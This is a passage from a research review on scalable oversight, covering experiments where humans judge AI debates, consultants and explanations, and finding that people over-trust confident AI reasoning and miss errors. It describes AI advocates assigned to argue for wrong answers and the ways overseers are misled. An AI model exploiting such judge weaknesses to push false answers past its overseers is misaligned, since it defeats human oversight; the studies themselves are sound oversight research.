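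In Michael and colleagues' study, judges did better with debates than with consultants, even though debaters showed them only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants showed 5.8%. The amount of quotation therefore can't explain the advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need less evidence for each claim because a claim becomes more believable when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't, as in Irving's game with the photograph. But the advantage could also come from who chooses the quotations. A dishonest consultant, who wants to hide the answer, chooses all of them, while in a debate half come from someone who wants to show it. Two debaters who exchanged quotations without arguing would give the judge the same advantage, so the result isn't clear evidence that argument helps.

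Some questions may still require argument. Of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, 26% had a right answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 26% the honest debater hadn't replied adequately to the other side. A sentence of explanation might help in such cases, as it might have helped Ought's rebutters, but a paragraph interpreting an ambiguous line might mislead.

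None of these studies separates the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments for human judges who can't see the story. A fairly simple test would be to remove the arguments from half of a set of finished debates, leaving only the quotations, and show each version to different judges. If people do as well with quotations alone, the arguments aren't helping them. A useful study would also have advocates prepare some debates knowing that they can only quote, because they might then choose more informative passages.

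### When the judge can see everything but can't follow it

A judge who hasn't read a story could, in principle, be given it to read, but giving computer code to someone who can't program is much less useful. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots with five judges who had never programmed and had previously worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was right. AI debaters or a consultant argued about the answer, and the judges could search the web.

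| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1: easier programs, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Pilot 2: harder programs, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

Both errors in the first set of debates concerned a program that appears to convert a number to another base. A normal conversion of 8 to base 3 gives 22. But this program subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3, so it goes from 8 to 5 to 2. Each of these numbers leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the output is 222. A person who can't program can check these steps by hand once someone has laid them out. But it is hard for that person to know that the program subtracts, and two advocates can contradict each other about it.

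The judges usually had easier clues. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world", and a consultant defending the answer 1 called the program's logic "abstract" and "metaphorical". Another consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5. In the second pilot, judges put 87.5% on the right answer when the consultant argued for the wrong one, but only about 66% when the consultant argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues had seen the same reversal with GPT-4.

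The researchers dropped the project and said it shouldn't count against debate. Consultancy was supposed to show that an expert AI could fool a layperson, but the AI rarely did. The models had been trained to be honest, and Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On easy programs, it sometimes switched to the right answer. On harder programs, it was more willing to argue for the wrong answer, but the honest debater also made more mistakes.

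The judges also rarely searched, and some who did typed in the name of a variable, which means nothing outside the program. This is a serious problem for debates between experts, because a dishonest debater could make up a consistent set of rules for the programming language if the judge has no source to check. In the debates about stories, software could confirm a quotation for the judge. But a judge who can't program has to find a reliable explanation of an operator, understand it, and apply it to the disputed line.

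Newer models argue better, and researchers have returned to tasks of this kind with weaker models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and a proposed answer, and so has to check the answer rather than recover a hidden text. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate was no better than a matched consultancy on coding and reasoning problems when the judges were small models, such as GPT-5-nano overseeing GPT-5-mini. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested stronger pairs, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. They did find an advantage over consultancy in code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A non-programmer may well be below the equivalent level for code, however good the debaters are.

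## Debates about facts on which judges already hold a view

The judges of the story debates had no opinion before the advocates spoke, because the questions were about fictional events. People who oversee an AI usually do have views. They may already think that the system is safe or that a drug works, and in a debate they then read a well-written defence of that belief. A judge who accepts whichever rationale fits their existing view will finish the debate more confident in it.

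Having a prior belief isn't a fault in itself, but it can lead a judge who weighs the arguments fairly to pick the wrong answer. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a 20% chance before the debate, and the arguments favour it by three to one. The odds move from 1:4 to 3:4, so the judge now gives the right answer a 43% chance and still picks the wrong one. A judge who started undecided would have reached 75%. Confirmation bias goes beyond having a prior belief, because it is the tendency to look for, notice and credit whatever supports that belief. It could produce the kind of systematic human error that the theory of debate doesn't yet handle.

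### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs on questions such as whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe and whether masks protect the wearer. The judges then assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from GPT-4o, which acted either as two opposing debaters or as a single consultant. In both roles, GPT-4o drew on reference sources and cited them with links.

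Across the two subjects, judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19 claims, judges who saw a debate were right 70.1% of the time, and debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics.

Mainstream judges gained more from debate than sceptics did, but this is only weak evidence that debate helps most when people are already close to the truth. Mainstream judges did somewhat worse than sceptics with a consultant and about equally well with a debate, so they may have gained more because they had more room to improve. The difference in gains could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

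The debaters knew nothing about the human judges. An AI that had worked with someone for months would know much about their beliefs and could tailor its arguments to them. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge only with AI judges playing assigned characters. Those judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. The knowledge did no visible harm, but the debater model, GPT-4o, wasn't trained to exploit it.

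### Little-known science, argued without sources

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. In one pair, an experimental reactor called the Joint European Torus either set a record of 59 megajoules of fusion energy or never produced any plasma.

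The study analysed judgments from 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not achieved controlled fusion. The researchers used this choice to divide them into those with a true general belief and those with a false one, and kept the two groups roughly equal in size by discarding some responses at random where necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

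Unlike the judges in the story debates, these people had no verified quotations, so they could compare the arguments only with each other and with what they already knew. For example, anyone who remembers Concorde can settle one dispute from a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flight. One debater said that Concorde had entered service in 1976 and that a US ban had kept it off profitable routes. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

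The example also shows how the rules may have helped the honest side. Each debater had to argue in line with a general statement, so the dishonest one had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A shrewder strategy would have been to concede that Concorde was one and dispute only the details of American policy.

### What 57.6% amounts to

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about where it was, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Two further groups also read debates and answered again before going on to discuss the question with others. Converting the published percentages into numbers of people shows who changed their minds:

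| | Right before | Right after | Started wrong, switched to right | Started right, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 | 39 | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Debate, judging alone (92) | 38 | 53 | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, before talking with other people (127) | 66 | 80 | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, before talking with two AIs (105) | 53 | 57 | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |

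With the consultant, people switched at about the same rate whether they started wrong (41%) or right (44%). In the three debate groups combined, 35% of those who started wrong switched, compared with 16% of those who started right. This is the best evidence in the study that opposing rationales help people tell true claims from false ones, rather than just making them doubt their initial view.

The final accuracy is less impressive, since random guessing between two options would get at least 53 of 92 answers right about 9% of the time. The improvement from 41.3% is significant (p = 0.028), but that starting point was unusually low. The consultancy group started ten points higher and so had less room to improve. After the sessions, the two groups were nine points apart, a gap too small to distinguish from zero with samples of this size.

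The estimate from all 324 debate readers is steadier. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than guessing, but the gain is 10 points rather than 16. About two in five still chose the false statement after reading the case against it.

The balanced sample matters too, because accuracy depended heavily on what people believed beforehand. Among those who judged alone, accuracy rose with debate from 61.7% to 70.2% for people with a true general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% for people with a false one, though neither change is significant on its own. The second group gained more, but most of them still ended up wrong. At the same rates, overall accuracy would have been 65% if four-fifths of the participants had held the true general belief, and about 50% if four-fifths had held the false one. The figure of 57.6% therefore depends on the mix of beliefs in the sample,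 and an overseer's accuracy could be well above or below it.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. After the debate about supersonic policy, for example, some people answered whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than chance, compared with 50.6% on the original questions before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because accuracy was nearly the same in the group that answered about the debated statement. But the uncertainty on that comparison ranges from 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better, so the carry-over could be complete or absent.

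No outside experts checked the statements, and some are open to argument. For example, the study counts people as mistaken if they say 3D printing hasn't yet produced human organs, but whether it has depends on what one calls an organ.

### Voting and talking it over

To see whether groups would do better, the researchers sorted 216 of the debate readers into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Each reader had answered alone, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident readers raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the highest in the study, though the difference is only two groups.

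That is roughly the gain expected from cancelling out individual mistakes, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time will produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. Voting did little to correct a shared false belief. With weighted votes, groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 86.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most held the false one.

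Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. An overseer could act on the confident judgments and send the rest for further checking, but about a quarter of those confident judgments would be wrong.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chatting had worked far better in Cicero, probably because those workers could check each objection against the sentence or word list in front of them. Here, people had no way to check a new argument, so talking could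 make them more confident without helping them find out who was right.

### Models with borrowed beliefs

The same debates gave mixed results with AI judges. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of a statistically significant drop. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate and might be misled by it.

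To imitate prejudiced judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly towards its assigned belief, as one might fear with a prejudiced person. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false, although neither change was significant. A single consultant moved the model away from its assigned belief, whether true or false. Other models responded differently, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debates in which it started with a false belief. The prompt told models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of these results may reflect how a model resolves conflicting instructions.

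Panels of identical models tended to follow the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Models in a correct minority gave up their view more often than models in an incorrect minority. Seven-judge panels drawn from five different models gained six points from deliberation, but the researchers had also given these judges different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models caused the gain.

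### Knowing some answers and trusting the AI for the rest

Outside experiments, a person usually hears from one AI and has reason to think it's normally right. Researchers study this situation through "sandwiching", in which a model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than the experts who can grade the results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. The researchers credited this partly to techniques such as cross-examining the model.

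Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. In the transcripts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, conversations averaged 4.5 messages from the person when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. People who sent no messages did best. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the study with a stronger model.

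A judge who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can look like a good overseer. Suppose the judge knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time, both on questions the judge knows and on those they don't. Alone, the judge scores 55%. By copying the model instead of guessing, they score $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%$, which is higher than either would score alone, without examining any arguments. They also catch 40% of the model's errors, but only on questions they could already answer, and they would catch none if the model knew everything they know.

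The transcripts can't prove that this happened. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so longer conversations would more often end in wrong answers even if cross-examination helped. The pattern was also absent in the other half of the study, which used the QuALITY stories. Nobody could know those answers in advance, and people still did better with the model than either did alone. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case that people were evaluating the model's reasons on MMLU, but it doesn't account for the whole result.

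Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. In the first, described in detail in the longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of them correctly when asked directly. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its original answers. Those who first read its arguments for both options reached 73%. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they raised it on the questions the model had got wrong.

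People overcame the model's original wrong answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model simply changed its answer. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its responses, or both. Catching a contradiction is a form of verification, but it works only when the model is inconsistent, and a more capable model may give the same wrong account every time.

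### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check the answers. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers stated their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI tools. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 75% were correct. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

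The lists didn't improve accuracy, as people who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73%, but the group was small and not randomly assigned, so it can't support a firm comparison.

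Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and even more confident after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer had to be correct. Another admitted that they did not understand the law well enough to decide and sided with the AI because they believed it was usually right.

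Some of this is reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in the AI's answer should go up to 82% after finding nothing and down to 43% after finding a contradiction. Their average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 66%, but in the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose.

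Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and people may have counted every agreement in the AI's favour. They may also have overestimated their ability to spot mistakes in an unfamiliar subject, and so read too much into finding none. The research still had some value, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But a person who reports being more certain after checking an AI's rationale hasn't necessarily learned anything about whether it's true. The effect persisted among the last 39 participants, whom the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer.

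### Opposition and trust

In all of these experiments, people given a single source mostly moved towards its answer. This did not help Carro and colleagues' participants, because their consultant argued for a wrong answer half the time. It did help the people who chatted with GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to about 70% after it, because the model was usually right. The experiments therefore don't show that people judge well with two advisers and badly with one.

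Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of Carro's questions right before seeing any debate. A person who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who read debates, but would have caught none of its mistakes. The clearest signs that opposing arguments help come from people who started out wrong or were shown a wrong AI answer.

The debate experiments also withhold the AI's own opinion, which real overseers will often know. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, so participants had no reason to favour either debater. Someone checking whether a trusted system is safe already knows or can guess what the system says about itself. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy" and warn that it could bias a judge before any debate begins. They knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a frontier model that argued only for the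 answer it preferred. Using questions on which the AI is sometimes wrong, researchers could tell half of the judges which side it favours before they read a debate. If those judges catch fewer of the AI's errors than the others, the benefit of hearing both sides depends partly on judges not knowing which side the AI favours.

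## Fact-checking experiments that separate evidence from explanation

If knowing the AI's opinion makes people worse at catching its mistakes, an obvious remedy is to hide the opinion and show only the material behind it. Several research groups have tried this with fact-checking and similar tasks, showing people only some parts of an AI's output (search results, quotations, reasoning or a verdict). They compared how well people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

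### One assistant, ten groups

Jain and colleagues began with 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already decided whether each sentence was accurate. An AI assistant rated every sentence about 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the majority. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers wanted to accept the assistant's ratings when its confidence was high and give people the rest, so they asked whether the assistant could still help people judge sentences on which it was less accurate than they were.

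Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated these sentences along with some easier ones. One group had no assistance and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. Everyone could search the web. The assistant's mistakes could go either way, since it might approve a false sentence or reject an accurate one. The last two columns show how people did when its verdict was right and when it was wrong, even in groups that never saw the verdict:

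| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
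| Overall verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

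("Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the group with no assistance. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Quoted evidence was the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Its two halves combine as they should:

$$0.605 \times 79.3\% + 0.395 \times 64.0\% = 73.3\%.$$

The same calculation for people with no assistance gives 67.4%, which is consistent with the 67.3% in the paper's appendix but not with the 69.3% under its main chart. Evidence therefore raised accuracy by six points rather than four.

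The statistical support for that improvement is moderate (p = 0.023). If none of the nine kinds of help tested had any effect, at least one would still show a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. Evidence significantly outperformed only two of the other eight, the verdict with a confidence score and the pair of opposing outputs. The harm from reasoning with verdicts is much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

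### Which part misleads people

People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about 17 points lower than that of people with no help. They had read several warnings that the information could be misleading, and they saw a label beside the verdict saying it could be incorrect.

Neither reasoning without a verdict nor the overall verdict alone caused significant over-reliance, but the estimates for these groups still correspond to drops of roughly four to eight points when the assistant was wrong. The largest drop just missed significance (p = 0.054), while an almost identical drop for a verdict with a confidence score just reached it (p = 0.042). It seems likely that reasoning and verdicts each draw people towards the AI's answer, and do so more strongly together.

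Removing the verdict doesn't remove the AI's opinion, because the reasoning usually reveals it. In a sample of the output, the assistant checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It reasons that they are, because adults need 40 mg a day and 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. But one of the quotations it cites describes the vitamin C content of strawberries as "highly variable" and generally between 5 and 50 mg per 100 grams, which the reasoning doesn't mention. Strawberries may well be a good source anyway, but readers need the quotations to see that 58.8 mg is above the usual range.

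This may be why evidence didn't hurt people when the assistant was wrong. If the assistant found good quotations but drew the wrong conclusion from them, people who saw only the quotations could draw a better one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the sentences by the final verdict, not by the quality of the quotations, so their results don't show how people handle accurate quotations that give a false impression, like those about "rich kids" in Ought's experiment. The assistant's task was also to find the truth, and an AI that chose quotations to mislead would probably do more damage.

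### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues then combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had the quoted evidence. The combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone.

Practice could explain much of the difference between 91.3% and 89.3%. The unassisted ratings came from the first round of the study, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. In a third round, the researchers compared practised people with and without help. Without assistance, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The combined system now scored almost the same with unassisted people (90.3%) as with people who saw evidence (90.5%).

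The full output, with verdicts and confidence, reduced the practised raters' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. An experienced rater who defers to an assistant that is right 60.5% of the time loses more accuracy than a beginner does. This matters for oversight because people who check AI output professionally will usually have had practice.

Offering extra pay for accuracy didn't stop people who saw reasoning and verdicts from relying too much on them. The researchers offered some people double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people working without assistance, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the assistant had got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without the bonus), but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. None of the nine kinds of help saved time, and people took longest when they had only the search results.

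### Explanations in place of evidence

In other experiments, explanations saved people a lot of time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Without help, people were right 59% of the time. Ten Wikipedia passages raised this to 73%, and a one-paragraph explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) raised it to 74%. People took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

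How useful the explanation was depended on whether ChatGPT's verdict, which the explanation always stated, was right. It was right on only 78% of the claims. On those claims, people who read the explanation were right 87% of the time, compared with 79% for people who read the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read the explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people who had no help. Many of these explanation readers wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

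Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off when people checked answers about a document. An AI had filled in a table with answers from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where the study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some answers so that 30% were wrong. Of the 162 participants, a third could open the whole article, a third saw three passages from it, and a third saw an explanation from a language model but not the article.

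Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences weren't significant. The groups did differ in how often they accepted an answer, at 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% respectively. Those two sets of figures are enough to recover error detection, $q_0$. If $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the share of answers accepted, then with 30% of answers wrong

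$$a = 0.7q_1 + 0.3q_0, \qquad c = 0.7q_1 + 0.3(1-q_0),$$

so $q_0 = (a - c + 0.3)/0.6$. This gives a much less reassuring picture than overall accuracy:

| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The participants had a good reason to trust the explanations. Their instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, right or wrong. It mostly did, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, which presumably helped the participants. The 40% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about AI checkers that can't be trusted, but it may exaggerate the problem when people know that an explanation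 comes from the system that gave the answer.

The passages had a different weakness, because three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm an answer that summarises several parts of an article. People who had the whole article tended to judge such answers more accurately. People who had only the passages seem to have rejected answers when they couldn't find support, which works well for a made-up location, such as when one answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. The search looked for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, so a wrong answer tended to bring up text that didn't support it.

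In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found that people caught more of an AI's errors when given links to sources than when given explanations. Their 308 participants answered difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a fictional AI's answer. The AI was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. When the AI was wrong and gave only an answer, people were right 21.8% of the time. This is so low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong anyway. Links raised it to 31.8%, while an explanation lowered it to 17.2%.

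An explanation may still be the better choice if the AI is usually right. Each of these four studies gives people's accuracy with evidence and with an explanation, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. From these it is possible to work out how reliable the AI would have to be for the explanation to give higher overall accuracy:

| Study | Evidence: AI right / AI wrong | Explanation: AI right / AI wrong | Explanation wins if the AI is right more than |
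|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 79% / 64% | 86% / 45% | 74% of the time |
| Si and colleagues | 79% / 54% | 87% / 35% | 70% of the time |
| Irons and colleagues | 84% / 81% | 98% / 40% | 74% of the time |
| Kim and colleagues | 73% / 32% | 78% / 17% | 75% of the time |

(In the row for Jain and colleagues, people with the explanation also had the evidence and verdicts. In the other rows, the explanation replaced the evidence.)

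The consistency of the last column is probably partly luck, because the estimates are uncertain. The calculation also assumes that people would treat an AI that is right 95% of the time just as they treated the AIs in these experiments. But it shows why explanations could look better and better as AI improves if they are judged by overall accuracy. With a 95% accurate AI and the figures from Jain and colleagues, people would be right 84% of the time with reasoning and verdicts and 79% with evidence alone. But they would miss 55% of the AI's mistakes with reasoning and verdicts, compared with 36% with evidence alone.

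### Explanations on top of evidence

Products that answer questions often show an explanation and its sources together, so it matters whether explanations still do harm when people also have the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no sign that they do. They showed 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and how certain it was. Everyone could open two documents with one click. One group got no further explanation, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of its certainty. The version of the study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds a direct test, which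 found no significant difference in over-reliance (p = 0.307).

The other studies also had people who saw both evidence and an explanation, but their results look worse:

| Study | What people had to decide | How they reached the evidence | Did the explanation also bring the verdict? | AI errors caught without and with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Whether a sentence was accurate | Quotations beside the sentence | Yes | 64%, about 45% |
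| Si and colleagues | Whether a claim was true | Ten passages beside the claim | Yes | 54%, 43% |
| Kim and colleagues | The answer to a question | Links to websites | No, everyone saw it | 32%, 23% |
| Warren and colleagues | Whether to use the AI's verdict | Two documents, one click away | No, everyone saw it | 64%, 61% (verdict) or 68% (certainty) |

The results disagree partly because the experiments differed in who knew the AI's verdict. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues and Si and colleagues, people who saw only evidence didn't know what the AI had concluded, so the fall combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of learning the verdict. In the other two, everyone already knew the AI's answer, and the explanation had less to add. An overseer checking an AI's answer also knows it already. The verdict can be hidden when the AI is assisting the judge, but not when its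 answer is being judged.

Access to the evidence probably matters as well. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. Opening a document inside the experiment takes less effort than following a link to a long web page and finding the relevant line. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although those who clicked may simply have been more careful.

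Explanations also reduced how much people read. In the group that Warren and colleagues gave no explanation, people opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. But reading the evidence isn't enough to cancel the effect of an explanation. Si and colleagues' participants spent 2.7 minutes on each claim when they had both passages and an explanation, slightly longer than with the passages alone, and they still did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. (This comparison rests on only 16 people in each group, each of whom saw four or five wrong explanations, so the true difference could be much larger or could be nothing.)

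Warren and colleagues also gave people a different decision, which was whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In an early trial, people had judged whether claims were true, but they often ignored the AI because they could just read the documents. Choosing more research when the verdict is wrong counts as avoiding an error, even though the person may not have noticed anything wrong. People also turned down 27% of the right verdicts. Every verdict came with a certainty score, and half of these scores were below 50%, an unusually clear hint not to trust the AI.

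The explanations themselves may have been easier to check. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, and its explanation quoted a line saying that a well-placed windmill could do so in three years or less. A reader could find that line in the document and see what it said about badly placed ones. The researchers had also edited some explanations so they referred properly to the evidence. But Si and colleagues' explanations also cited the passages, so references alone can't account for the better result.

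The studies may not disagree as much as they seem to. Warren and colleagues had about 70 people in each group, and each person judged only four wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed a ten-point rise in over-reliance. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on wrong answers fell nine points when they added an explanation to links. We might reasonably expect an explanation to do a little harm when people already know the verdict and have the evidence in front of them, and more harm when the evidence is harder to reach.

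### Arguments for both verdicts

Another way to keep people from simply adopting the AI's opinion is to have it argue both sides. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write one paragraph saying that a claim was true and another saying that it was false. On claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% with that explanation to 56% with both paragraphs. But on claims where the single explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. People who read both paragraphs did no better than those who read the Wikipedia passages.

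One claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT wrote one paragraph that put him third and another that put him fifth, which is correct. Both cited Wikipedia. Without a quotation from it, readers who had only the two paragraphs couldn't tell which one reported Wikipedia correctly, and some chose the wrong one.

Jain and colleagues did include quotations when they showed people two complete outputs with opposite verdicts, in effect a debate with one turn each. This didn't help people when the assistant's preferred verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong. People may have ignored the outputs because together they contained twice as much text as any other version. The model also wasn't trained to argue for an assigned side, and neither output could respond to the other. The result resembles those of Parrish and colleagues, who found that quotations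 helped judges but the arguments built on them did not.

### Mistakes that show in the explanation

Explanations sometimes helped people catch errors, mostly when they were visibly flawed. One claim that Si and colleagues tested was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, even though its explanation said that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people who had only an explanation correctly overruled it, the most common reason was this kind of contradiction (41% of cases). People who also had the passages relied mainly on those.

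Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations they had prepared for wrong answers. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. Even with a contradiction, about 70% of people agreed with Theta's wrong answer. Only three questions had contradictions, so those questions may just have been easier.

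This kind of help depends on the AI explaining its mistakes badly, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment. The explanations in these studies came from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a small open model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that more powerful models may mislead people more persuasively. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find contradictions and highlight them for the reader. That might help the 70% who missed them, but the software would find nothing to highlight in a wrong explanation that is consistent.

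## Candidate answers with rationales, and tasks split into parts

An AI can also give the judge several candidate answers to choose from, each with a reason, instead of a single verdict. Or it can split the question into subtasks, complete the ones it is sure of and leave the rest to the judge. Two overlapping groups of researchers tried both kinds of help in 2026 on many kinds of task.

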